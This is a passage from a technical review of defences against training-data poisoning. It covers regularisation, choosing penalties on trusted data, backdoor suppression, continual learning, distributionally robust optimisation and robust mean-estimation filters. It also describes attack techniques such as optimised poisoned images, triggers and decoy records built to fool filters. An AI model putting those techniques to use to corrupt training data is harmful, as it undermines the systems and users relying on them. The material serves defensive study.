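For λ = 0.1, the cap on model size is 4.47. It holds even if the attacker can submit inputs of any length, a case where the stability bound is useless. Any two fits are at most 8.94 apart, but that is still far enough to reverse every prediction. Squared loss has no such cap, because the loss at θ = 0 grows with the size of the labels.

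### A kernel matrix corrected for false labels

An ordinary support vector machine already has an L2 penalty. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, proposed a further change to make it more robust to flipped labels. It uses a second way of writing the training problem, in which each training example has a weight αᵢ. The score of a new input x is the sum of αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x), plus an intercept. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Training chooses the weights, within limits, to maximise

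sum of αᵢ − ½ · sum over all pairs i, j of αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Suppose each label flips independently with probability μ. The product yᵢyⱼ of the labels of two different examples changes sign if exactly one of them flips, so on average it is (1 − 2μ)² times its true value. The product of a label with itself is always 1. The correction builds these averages into the kernel matrix, which holds the similarity between every pair of training examples. It multiplies each off-diagonal entry by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 for μ = 10%, and leaves the diagonal unchanged.

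This correction is a penalty in another form. Multiplying only the off-diagonal entries by 0.64 is the same as multiplying the whole matrix by 0.64 and then adding back 0.36 of the diagonal. The added part contributes 0.36 times the sum of αᵢ²K(xᵢ, xᵢ), which penalises giving any one example a large weight. An ordinary support vector machine often relies on a few examples near the boundary, and the correction spreads the weight over more examples. If the diagonal entries are equal, the weights within each class become equal as μ approaches 50%, and the classifier comes close to comparing a new input with the average of each class.

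In what they described as a preliminary investigation, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker who manipulates part of the training data can subvert an ordinary support vector machine. The correction is derived by assuming that labels are flipped at random, but an attacker chooses which labels to flip and can do the same damage with fewer flips. The defender also has to guess μ. Spreading the weights should make the model less dependent on any single false label, but the averaging argument does not limit the damage from a set of false labels chosen by an attacker.

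### Malware detectors with a fixed penalty

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net on the detection of malicious PDF files. They represented each file by its counts of 114 keywords. They capped each count at 20 and noted that without a cap an attacker could add keywords indefinitely and influence training arbitrarily. Each training set had 300 files and each test set 5,000, and they averaged the results over five pairs of sets.

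The attacker started with a full set of added files and adjusted them one at a time, over several rounds, in the direction that raised the trained model's loss on clean data fastest. With 75 added files, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set, the lasso's error rose from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Attackers who had only a separate sample of 300 files from the same source did about as well as attackers who knew the training set. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage.

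The attack affected the choice of features sooner than it affected the error. Xiao and colleagues compared the features with the largest parameters before and after poisoning, using an index that is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they overlap only as much as expected by chance. Two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 would share about eight on average (30 × 30/114). With less than 5% poison (fewer than 16 files), the lasso's index fell almost to zero.

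Xiao and colleagues suggest that the lasso is vulnerable to poisoning because it selects a small set of features. This selection makes a model less sensitive to random variation in the data but introduces some systematic error. Poisoning adds to that error, so a method that starts with more of it is easier to exploit. Ridge regression spreads its weight over more features, so each poisoned file may have less effect.

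The experiment shows that penalised models can be very vulnerable, but the penalties may still have helped, because Xiao and colleagues did not test a model without one. They also held λ constant in their attack, whereas a defender might change it in response to poisoned data.

### Choosing the penalty on trusted data

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that experiments with a constant λ make regularisation look worse than it is. In the 2023 paper's setting, the defender trains on the possibly poisoned data and picks the λ whose model has the lowest loss on a small trusted set.

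The experiments used three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 images. The trusted set had 500 images for the first two pairs and 1,000 for the third. The attacker replaced between 0% and 35% of the training images, in batches of 350, and knew everything, including the trusted set.

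The attack starts with copies of training images whose labels the attacker has flipped. A program then repeats three steps:

1. It trains the model on the poisoned data with the current λ.
2. It changes the pixels of the poisoned images in the direction that raises the loss on the trusted set.
3. It changes λ in the direction that lowers that same loss.

The program finds these directions by working backwards through the training run and calculating how the final model would respond to each change. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the resulting λ with three fixed values and averaged the test errors over ten random splits of the data. The results for logistic regression follow.

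| Choice of λ | Error without attack | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | low | rises sharply |
| Chosen by cross-validation on clean data | low | rises sharply |
| Very large | higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | rises moderately |
| Chosen on the trusted set | low | rises moderately |

The second row resembles the setting of Xiao and colleagues, so the two papers' results agree when λ is set to suit clean data and kept fixed, but their conclusions differ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the best λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off, so a stronger penalty compensated for a stronger attack up to a point.

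The behaviour of a very large λ is easier to understand from the logistic loss itself. When the parameters are close to zero, every example has nearly the same slope of ½, and apart from the intercept the fit is roughly

θ ≈ (1/2λ) · average of y·x.

For balanced classes, this weight vector points from the average negative image to the average positive one. Such a classifier misses finer differences between the classes, so it makes more errors on clean data. But a poisoned image contributes to the average only in proportion to its share of the data, and the attacker can no longer gain extra influence by placing it where the genuine images do little to constrain the model.

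A small synthetic example by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, with 16 training points per class, shows the same effect. Without a penalty, one poisoned point could move the boundary between the classes considerably. With a penalty weight of 20, the boundary moved only slightly wherever the attacker put the point. The weight that gave the lowest error on trusted data was much larger when the poisoned point lay where it could do the most harm.

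L1 and L2 penalties gave similar protection on the image data, although the L1 penalty does not by itself guarantee stability. This suggests that choosing λ on clean data contributed as much to the protection as the form of the penalty. A very large L2 penalty, though, preserved the choice of features better than a very large L1 penalty.

### What the trusted set contributes

The result depends on the trusted data being clean. Ordinary cross-validation, which divides the collected data into parts and tests on each in turn, would not replace the trusted data because every part would contain poison. A model that fits the poison closely could score better than one that does not. In an earlier version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) suggest that a defender may be able to vouch for a few data sources, or may obtain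 clean data when recalibrating a system.

When the defender chose λ using a trusted set, a smaller set gave lower test errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a larger one gave lower errors on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the attacker also optimises the poison against the trusted set. If the set is small, the poison can become specific to those few images and do less harm on others. A defender who keeps the trusted data secret might see a different pattern.

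The comparison omits a simpler use of the trusted data, which is to train only on the 500 trusted images. No poison could affect that model, and for a task as easy as telling 0 from 8, it might do well enough to make the penalty unnecessary. Without this baseline, it is hard to say how much the 5,000 suspect images helped at 35% poison.

These measurements used a strong attack, but a stronger one may exist. The search for poisoned images can stop at a poor solution, and the program fixed each batch of 350 before starting the next, so the attacks at high poison fractions may be weaker than the best possible. The direction of the effect looks fairly robust, since Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, had found the same pattern with a different clothing pair and with photographs of dogs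 and fish.

Koh and colleagues found in 2018 that stronger regularisation can make some models easier to poison. This does not directly contradict the results of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, because in the 2018 study the attacker had to get past outlier detectors and the defender had no trusted set for adjusting λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also say that the different assumptions rule out a direct comparison.

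In the 2023 experiments, the penalty helped small neural networks with two hidden layers more than it helped logistic regression. A network's decision boundary is more flexible, so an attacker can distort it more and a penalty can prevent more damage. When each layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose faster as the fraction of poisoned data increased, which suggests that the attack affected those layers most. But separate penalties gave about the same test error as a single one. At high poison fractions, the learned λ did slightly worse than a very large fixed one, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation.

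These experiments all concern availability attacks. Clean images do not contain a backdoor's trigger, so a backdoor can leave the average loss on a trusted set almost unchanged. A defender who chooses λ by that loss would then have little reason to raise it.

### Backdoors and the cost of suppressing them

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses backdoors in kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can fit curved relationships and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds m nearly identical examples with a false label. If their effect on the trigger dominates that of all other examples, the attack changes the output on the trigger by

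k₀ · (target label) · m/(nλ + km),

where k₀ measures the similarity between the trigger input and the poisoned examples, and k that of the poisoned examples to one another. If both similarities are 1, dividing by n gives a simple rule. The output moves towards the target by the fraction

ε/(λ + ε).

At ε = 3%, the backdoor reaches 75% of its target strength for λ = 0.01, 23% for λ = 0.1 and 3% for λ = 1. The penalty suppresses the backdoor only when λ is large compared with the poison fraction. The formula does not depend on whether the labels are true, so it also applies to a genuine group of similar examples that stands apart from the rest of the data. A penalty that reduces a 3% backdoor to about a quarter of its strength does the same to a genuine pattern found in such a group when it makes up 3% of the data.

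Granziol's own defence penalises how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input, rather than the size of the parameters. It adds (κ/2) times the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. According to Granziol, this amounts to a larger ridge penalty in linear regression. In nonlinear models, it discourages sharp responses to particular input patterns, which backdoor triggers rely on.

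Granziol proves that in kernel ridge regression a larger κ always reduces the model's capacity to fit its training data and increases its training error. Granziol concludes more broadly that no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power. The theorem covers one kind of penalty in one kind of model, so it does not establish this broader claim. It also concerns fit to the training data, not accuracy on new data.

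The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Granziol trained 110-layer image classifiers on data containing a small visible trigger. The table shows results with 2% of the training data poisoned. These networks also used data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and attack success is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label.

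| κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminates the backdoor, but accuracy is 5.7 percentage points lower than with the weakest penalty. After 450 epochs with the same strongest penalty, the attack succeeds 70.68% of the time. Much of the apparent protection may therefore have come from stopping training before the network had learned the trigger. The paper describes some of its networks as immune to poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

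Granziol also reports that longer training improves the best available combinations of accuracy and safety. The table partly supports this. Training for 450 epochs with κ = 30,000 gives 1.4 points more accuracy than 90 epochs with κ = 10,000, with the same attack success. But 450 epochs with κ = 100,000 gives almost the same results as 90 epochs with κ = 30,000. Data augmentation helped when Granziol combined it with the penalty but was not an effective defence on its own.

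### Penalising change from one task to the next

In continual learning, a model learns from a sequence of tasks and loses access to the earlier data. Many methods penalise the distance from the previous model, so that training on task t minimises

average loss on task t + (λ/2)‖θ − θₜ₋₁‖².

If the average gradient has length at most L, a single task, poisoned or not, can move the model by at most L/λ. But an attacker who poisons many tasks can push the model a little further with each one.

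Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study when penalties of this form let the model converge to the best one as the number of tasks T grows. They allow λ to vary by task and by direction in parameter space. They distinguish attacks by how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether the changes have a nonzero average.

They prove that, for some problems, no such penalty can guarantee convergence if the attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks with changes that have a nonzero average. The same is true when the changes average zero but their allowed squared size grows at least in proportion to T. A linear model fitted to all the tasks together shows why. If 10% of equally informative tasks push the parameters the same way, the fitted parameters move by 10% of that push, however many tasks arrive. Changes that average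 zero mostly cancel out. If their squared size is M, they leave a squared error of order M/T, which vanishes as T grows only if M grows more slowly than T.

When the attacker poisons only a fixed number K of the T tasks, Hu and Duan propose comparing each update with the one before it. If the two disagree too much, the learner discards both and returns to the older model. They describe a rejection as an infinitely strong penalty, which prevents any update and makes regularisation a form of data sanitisation. They prove that the remaining squared error is of order K²/(δT), where δ is the allowed probability of a false alarm. For a fixed δ, doubling the number of poisoned tasks therefore requires four times as many tasks in total to reach the same error.

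For frequent changes that average zero and are not too large, the derived penalty is stronger in the directions where such noise would do the most damage. The proof that it converges faster than an existing method covers only the special case where the directions needing protection stay the same over time. Both convergence proofs assume linear regression in which all tasks share the same true parameters and the attacker changes only the labels.

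Hu and Duan also ran experiments that go beyond those assumptions. They divided each of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them. They trained a whole neural network on CIFAR-10, but only a final linear layer on top of an existing network on CIFAR-100. Comparing updates detected every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack.

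The detector in these experiments raised an alarm when the disagreement exceeded a multiple of its recent average, but the proof uses a threshold calculated from the noise in the labels, so the good detection rates are not a test of the guarantee. An attacker who knew the rule could also try to raise the recent average gradually, much as slowly increasing chaff did in the network-traffic experiments.

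iCaRL, a method that stores examples from earlier tasks, did better under occasional attacks than a standard penalty without the detector. It did much worse when the attacker added noise to most tasks. Clean stored examples can counteract a poisoned task, but they help less when most of the data to be stored are already poisoned.

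## Training for the worst nearby distribution

Defenders usually set a penalty's weight by trying different values on clean data or a trusted set. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the defender instead decides how far the genuine distribution might lie from the training data, and for some losses that decision determines both the form and the weight of the penalty.

DRO chooses the parameters θ that minimise

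the highest average loss under Q, over all distributions Q in an ambiguity set.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes this set as the distributions consistent with what the decision-maker knows. It often contains every distribution within a radius ρ of the training data. The "robust optimization" entry in NIST's 2019 glossary describes a similar game, in which the opponent moves individual training points.

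### Measuring distance by moving data

The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance the points must move to turn one into the other. In the sensor example, replacing the reading of 1 with 1,000 moves a tenth of the data by 999, so the distance is 99.9. Shifting all ten readings by 99.9 gives the same distance. The distance can therefore be the same whether one point moves a long way or many points each move a little.

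For labelled data, the defender also has to decide how much a changed label adds to the distance between two examples. In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) take the distance between the inputs and add κ if the label is flipped. They interpret κ as the defender's trust in the labels. If κ is infinite, only the inputs can change.

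### From a worst case to a penalty

In logistic regression with labels y of +1 and −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(θ·x))). Suppose an opponent can move the inputs by an average distance of at most ρ but cannot change the labels.

1. The loss changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the score θ·x.
2. Moving an input by a distance d changes its score by at most ‖θ‖d.
3. The opponent can therefore raise the average loss by at most ρ‖θ‖.
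4. The opponent can also get as close to this limit as they like. They pick a small share p of the data and move each of those inputs by ρ/p in the most harmful direction. Over such long distances the loss rises by almost ‖θ‖ per unit moved, so the average rises by nearly p · ‖θ‖ · ρ/p = ρ‖θ‖.

Hence

worst-case loss = training loss + ρ‖θ‖.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved this for any way of measuring the distance between inputs. The choice of distance determines the norm in the penalty. Straight-line distance gives the ordinary length of θ, and counting only the largest change in any one feature gives the L1 penalty. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) lists the same result for the hinge, absolute and Huber losses. The result fails for squared loss, because moving a share p of the data by ρ/p adds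 a term of order p · (ρ/p)² = ρ²/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks.

The strength of the penalty here is the radius ρ, measured in the same units as the inputs. With ρ = 0.1, training finds the model that does best after an opponent has moved the inputs by 0.1 on average. The usual argument for a penalty, that it helps a model generalise, does not specify how strong the penalty should be.

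This penalty uses the norm of the parameters, while the L2 penalty uses its square. On any one dataset, if the penalty has weight ρ and the fitted parameters have nonzero norm R, the L2 penalty with λ = ρ/R gives the same fit. But the L2 penalty's limit on how far poison can move the parameters does not apply here, because the unsquared norm does not add curvature in every direction.

### Farokhi's guarantee against poisoning

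*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) applies this idea to poisoned training data. The defender considers all distributions within a distance ρ of the poisoned data, with ρ large enough to include the genuine distribution P. The worst loss over this set is then at least as high as the loss under P.

Farokhi assumes Huber's contamination model, with Q as the attacker's distribution. The argument runs as follows.

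1. The mixture of P and Q lies within ε · W(Q, P) of P, where W is the Wasserstein distance, because only a share ε of the data has to move.
2. With probability at least 1 − γ, the finite training set lies within some distance ζ of the mixture.
3. A radius of ρ = ζ + ε · W(Q, P) is therefore large enough.
4. If the loss changes by at most L(θ) for each unit that a record moves, the worst-case loss is at most the training loss plus ρL(θ).

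So, with probability at least 1 − γ,

expected loss on genuine data ≤ training loss on the poisoned data + ρ · L(θ).

This holds for any model, convex or not, provided L(θ) is finite. Farokhi's main theorem uses one symbol for both the fraction of poisoned data and the probability that the guarantee fails. The lemma behind it treats them as separate parameters, so a defender facing 20% poisoned data need not accept a 20% chance of failure.

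The assumptions are more restrictive than they appear from the formula. Under Huber's model, the attacker cannot tailor the poison to the sample. Very large values must be rare, even in the poisoned data. The defender also has to know, or overestimate, both ε and the distance between Q and P. When records have many features, ζ shrinks slowly as more records are added. With 14 inputs and one label, halving ζ takes 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as many records.

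For logistic regression, Farokhi derives the penalty ρ(X + Y + 2)‖θ‖, where X is the length of the longest possible input and Y the largest label. It is stronger than ρ‖θ‖ partly because it allows the labels to move too. For linear regression with squared loss, the records must lie in a bounded region, and the penalty is ρ times

(X + 1)‖θ‖² + Y‖θ‖.

This second formula accounts for how the loss changes with the inputs but not with the label. At θ = 0 the penalty is zero, although the loss is y²/2 and still depends on y. For linear regression, the proof therefore covers altered inputs but not altered labels.

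### Wine, houses and incomes

Farokhi tested the penalties on three datasets, using half of each for training and half for testing.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 1,599 | quality score from 0 to 10 | inputs replaced by Gaussian noise of variance 4, or scores set to 10 |
| Boston housing | 506 | median house price | inputs replaced by Gaussian noise of variance 100 |
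| Adult (1994 US census) | 48,842 | income above or below $50,000 | labels flipped |

On the wine data, the penalised models did better than the unpenalised one under both attacks once there was enough poison, but worse when there was none. They also did better under attack on the housing data. On the Adult data, the penalty made logistic regression more robust to flipped labels.

These attacks were much weaker than the optimised ones in the experiments on L1 and L2 penalties, because nobody chose the poisoned records to do the most damage. Farokhi also compared several fixed penalty weights across a range of poison fractions, instead of using the theorem to calculate the weight from each fraction. The experiments therefore add to the evidence that penalties help, but they barely test whether the calculated radius is a good choice.

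### How large the radius has to be

A defender rarely knows the attacker's distribution Q, but doesn't need to if all accepted records lie in a region of diameter D. Replacing a fraction ε of the points moves each replaced point by at most D, and so moves the dataset by at most εD, even if the attacker inspects the data first. Apart from sampling error, a radius of ρ = εD is therefore always enough.

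Without a bounded region, no finite radius is safe. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary outliers, which have to be moved back so far that the radius must be large. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, note that in some simple regression problems, contamination can make the excess loss of standard Wasserstein DRO infinite.

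Even with a bounded region, the safe radius can make the model useless. Suppose a logistic regression without an intercept accepts inputs of length up to B, so that D = 2B and ρ = 2εB. At θ = 0, the gradient of each record's loss is half as long as its input, so the average gradient has length at most B/2. The penalty keeps the fit at θ = 0 if ρ is at least the length of the average gradient. Once ε reaches 25%, this happens whatever the data. A smaller ε is often enough, because the gradients of different records partly cancel. If the average of y·x has length 0.2B, the fit stays at θ = 0 once ε reaches 5%.

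This calculation still assumes correct labels. If an attacker flips only positive labels to negative, moving inputs cannot restore the genuine share of positives, so when κ is infinite, no radius is large enough to include the genuine distribution. With a finite κ, a large enough radius includes it, but the worst-case loss rises. Flipping the label of a record with y(θ·x) = m raises its logistic loss by m, so the opponent gains most from the records that the model classifies most confidently.

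A cruder argument often gives a better bound. The attacker removed a share ε of the genuine records, and none of these can have a higher loss than the worst point in the region. So

average loss on the clean data ≤ training loss on the poisoned data + ε · log(1 + exp(B‖θ‖)).

For B‖θ‖ = 10 and 3% poison, the added term is 0.30, compared with εD‖θ‖ = 0.60 from the Wasserstein argument. The cruder bound, which gives 0.30, also covers false labels and is larger than the Wasserstein term only when B‖θ‖ is below about 0.48, where the model hardly distinguishes between inputs. The Wasserstein distance fits poisoning badly because it limits how far the data move, whereas a poisoner usually has a limited number of points and can place each of them anywhere in the region.

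The Wasserstein approach may not help at all when estimating a single number. Under the absolute loss |θ − z|, allowing the readings to move by ρ on average raises the worst-case loss by exactly ρ for every θ. The best estimate is the median with or without DRO, so all the protection comes from the loss.

### Opposite uses of the same weights

Other versions of DRO leave the points where they are and let the opponent change their weights. One of these, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss over the worst-fitting share α of the data. It can protect a small group of people whose records the model fits badly, even if the defender does not know who is in it. But poisoned records may fit badly too. If 3% of the records are poisoned and all fall within the worst-fitting 10%, they make up 30% of the data that CVaR trains on when α is 10%.

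Trimming does the opposite of CVaR. Suppose the 1 in the ten sensor readings is replaced by 1,000, and each method fits nine of the readings by squared loss. Trimming keeps the nine that fit best and gives an estimate of 5.4. CVaR keeps the nine that fit worst and gives 115.6, which is further from the genuine mean of 5 than the undefended mean of 104.9 is.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference between DRO and robust statistics to when the data change. DRO prepares for a change that comes after the model is fixed, so the defender minimises the worst-case loss. In robust statistics the contamination comes first, and the defender can try to undo it by searching for both the parameters and the corrected data that give the lowest loss. Blanchet and colleagues cite work by Jiang and Xie in which a search of this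 kind over weights produces the median.

Poisoning happens before training, so on this account it is a problem for robust statistics. Farokhi's guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the genuine distribution lies within the radius. But the set is centred on the poisoned data, so it also includes distributions that are further from the genuine one than the poisoned data is. In the sensor example, a radius of 99.9 around the poisoned readings allows any mean from 5 to 204.8.

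*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that Jiang and Xie justify their optimistic approach by its resemblance to known robust procedures rather than deriving its protection from first principles.

### Discarding the hardest examples first

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, measured how badly outliers affect the re-weighting versions of DRO. They trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 training records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and a second re-weighting method were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 records with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. Both methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then harmed ordinary training slightly and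 both DRO methods badly.

Their remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each batch, ignores the highest fraction ε and applies DRO to the rest. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair in photographs) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

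The gain on COMPAS is small, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals for CVaR with and without DORO overlap. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to select the best version of each model, although training did not need them.

DORO relies on bad records having higher losses than genuine hard cases. In one test on CelebA, the worst group's accuracy peaked when DORO ignored 0.5% of the records and declined when it ignored more. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of that dataset, so ignoring slightly more could remove a whole group that DRO is meant to protect. Nobody planted the outliers in these three datasets, but an attacker can give poisoned records a moderate loss, so that DORO keeps them and CVaR then increases their weight.

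Zhai and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser of the DORO objective has a CVaR loss on clean data that exceeds the best possible by order √ε, if the average of the squared loss values is bounded. Li and colleagues point out that there is no proof that the algorithm comes close to this minimiser.

Up-weighting hard examples can still work when some labels are wrong. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a method that up-weights high-loss images did better than random up-weighting and baselines without DRO when 10% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were flipped at random. The paper's explanation is that randomly mislabelled images have erratic losses, so they rarely stay among the hardest for long, while images from under-represented groups do. However, a poisoner can coordinate false labels so that their losses are consistent too.

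### Combining the two aims

Several recent methods try to protect small groups without giving more weight to bad data. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) combines trimming with re-weighting in models that predict the time until an event. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) study a single artificial neuron trained on several known groups with arbitrarily corrupted labels. Their efficient algorithm has a worst-case loss within a constant factor of the best possible, though a network is much more complex than one neuron.

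*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTER, which sets the weights without using the loss. It relies on a small trusted set with correct labels and known groups. For each training example, POTER calculates how much the cost of transporting the training data to the trusted data would rise if that example had more weight, and it gives more weight to examples for which the rise is small. POTER outperformed earlier methods on the worst group, even when the false labels were concentrated in small groups. But it compares examples by their features and recorded labels, so a clean-label attacker could try to get more weight for poisoned examples by making them resemble the trusted ones.

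Nietert and colleagues modify the Wasserstein distance by discarding the fraction ε of the data that contributes most to it and measuring the distance for the rest. The defender then no longer needs a huge radius to account for a few distant points. They also restrict the set to distributions with bounded variance in every direction. For losses that change at a limited rate, their bound on the excess loss is proportional to ρ + √(dε), where d is the number of features. With 1% poison, √(dε) rises from 0.1 for one feature to 1 for a hundred.

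Li and colleagues object to this dependence on d. They also show that as ρ shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR, so it favours badly fitting points even when the defender expects no change after training. In their own approach, the radius covers only the difference between the genuine distribution and the data the model will be used on, and a strong attacker may separately replace a fraction ε of the training set.

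For linear models with suitable losses, the change after training again becomes the penalty ρ‖θ‖. The algorithm resists the poison by replacing the averages of inputs used in each parameter update with robust estimates, not through this penalty. If the genuine inputs have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the resulting error in the worst-case loss is of order ‖θ*‖σ√ε, where θ* is the best parameter vector. Adding features can increase this error only through σ and θ*, but it also increases the number of records required.

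## Robust estimation in many dimensions

Li and colleagues' algorithm relies on robust estimates of whole vectors. Taking the median of each coordinate separately would not be enough, because errors too small to matter in one coordinate add up over thousands.

An attacker who adds forged records until they make up a fraction ε = 10% of the dataset can shift the median of a Gaussian feature by 0.14σ. If each record has d independent features, the same forged records can shift all d medians at once. The vector of medians then lies 0.14σ√d from the true mean, which is 14σ for 10,000 features.

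The forged records need not look unusual. If each lies σ above the true mean in every feature, no single value stands out. The whole record is 100σ from the true mean, but nearly all genuine records are between 98σ and 102σ away, because their own deviations add up in the same way. Removing distant records therefore does not help. This attack moves the ordinary mean by only 0.1σ per feature, or 10σ in total, so the median does worse than the mean it was meant to improve on.

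Diakonikolas and Kane show that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error that grows like ε√d. This attack moves the geometric median by about 11σ.

### Medians in every direction

One remedy is to use medians in every direction, rather than only along the d coordinate axes. For any vector v of length 1, the projections v·x of the genuine records x are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so with enough data the median of all the projections is within 0.14σ of the true mean's projection. Any other point whose projection is within 0.14σ of the median in every direction is therefore within 0.28σ of the true mean in every direction, so the distance between the two points is at most 0.28σ, regardless of the number of features.

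The Tukey median, which John Tukey proposed in the 1970s, combines all directions in a similar way. It is the point with the greatest depth, where depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through the point leaves on one side. For Gaussian data, its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions.

Finding the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, and the known shortcuts become less accurate as the number of features, d, grows. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that achieves the same error by checking enough directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. If it were 2^d, 100 features would need about 10³⁰ directions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this as a "striking tension between robustness and computational efficiency".

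### Forged records inflate the variance

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) and *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) independently resolved much of this tension. Both methods use the fact that a minority of records cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance in some direction.

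Suppose a share ε of forged records moves the mean by Δ in direction v. On average, those records must lie Δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. They therefore add roughly

ε · (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the variance along v. In the attack on 10,000 features, Δ is 10σ and ε is 10%, so the forged records add about 1,000σ² in a direction where genuine data have a variance of σ².

Standard software can quickly find the direction of greatest variance, without searching every direction, by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. An attacker can avoid inflating the variance by scattering the forged records in random directions, but the records' effects on the mean then largely cancel out.

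### The filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues used this fact to design an algorithm they call a filter. One version, from the survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, gives every record a weight of 1 and then repeats four steps.

1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what genuine data would have, stop and return the mean.
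4. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean along v. Take the share ε of records with the highest scores, and reduce their weights in proportion to their scores, so that the highest-scoring record drops to zero.

When the variance is well above normal, forged records account for at least half of the total score in step 4. Each round therefore removes at least as much forged weight as genuine weight. The forged records started with only a share ε of the total weight, so the filter removes at most about ε from the genuine records.

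Suppose each record has 100 yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1. In genuine records, each feature independently takes either value with equal probability, so the true mean is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction. An attacker supplies 10% of the data and sets every feature in those records to +1. Every record, genuine or forged, is then at a distance of exactly 10 from the true mean.

The forged records move the mean by 0.1 in each feature, a total distance of 1. Along the direction that weights all features equally, they project to 10, while the genuine records average 0. The variance in that direction is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9.9, compared with 0.9 in every perpendicular direction. Each record's score is its squared distance from the mean along the high-variance direction, which is (10 − 1)² = 81 for each forged record and 2 on average for genuine records. The forged records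 lose all their weight, and the mean returns to zero.

### Decoys

Lai and colleagues point out that an attacker can use some forged records as decoys, so that the direction of greatest variance does not indicate where the mean has moved. In the example, suppose 4% of the records are +1 in every feature. Another 3% are +1 in the first 50 features and −1 in the rest, and another 3% have the opposite pattern. The last two groups cancel out in the mean but produce a variance of 6.9 along their own direction, compared with only 4.7 in the direction in which the mean has moved.

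The first round of the filter removes the decoys but leaves the harmful 4%. In the second round, the harmful records produce the largest variance, about 5, and the filter removes them too. This is why the filter has to recompute the covariance after each round.

Lai and colleagues' algorithm splits the space in half rather than relying on a single direction. It first limits the influence of distant records, then separates the half of the directions with the most variance from the half with the least. In the low-variance half, the forged records cannot have moved the mean much, so the algorithm uses the ordinary mean. It repeats the procedure within the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, the error is of order εσ√(log d). For 10,000 features, √(log d) is about 3, compared with 100 for √d. Their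 program took a couple of seconds on 5,000 records with 500 features.

### The guarantee and its conditions

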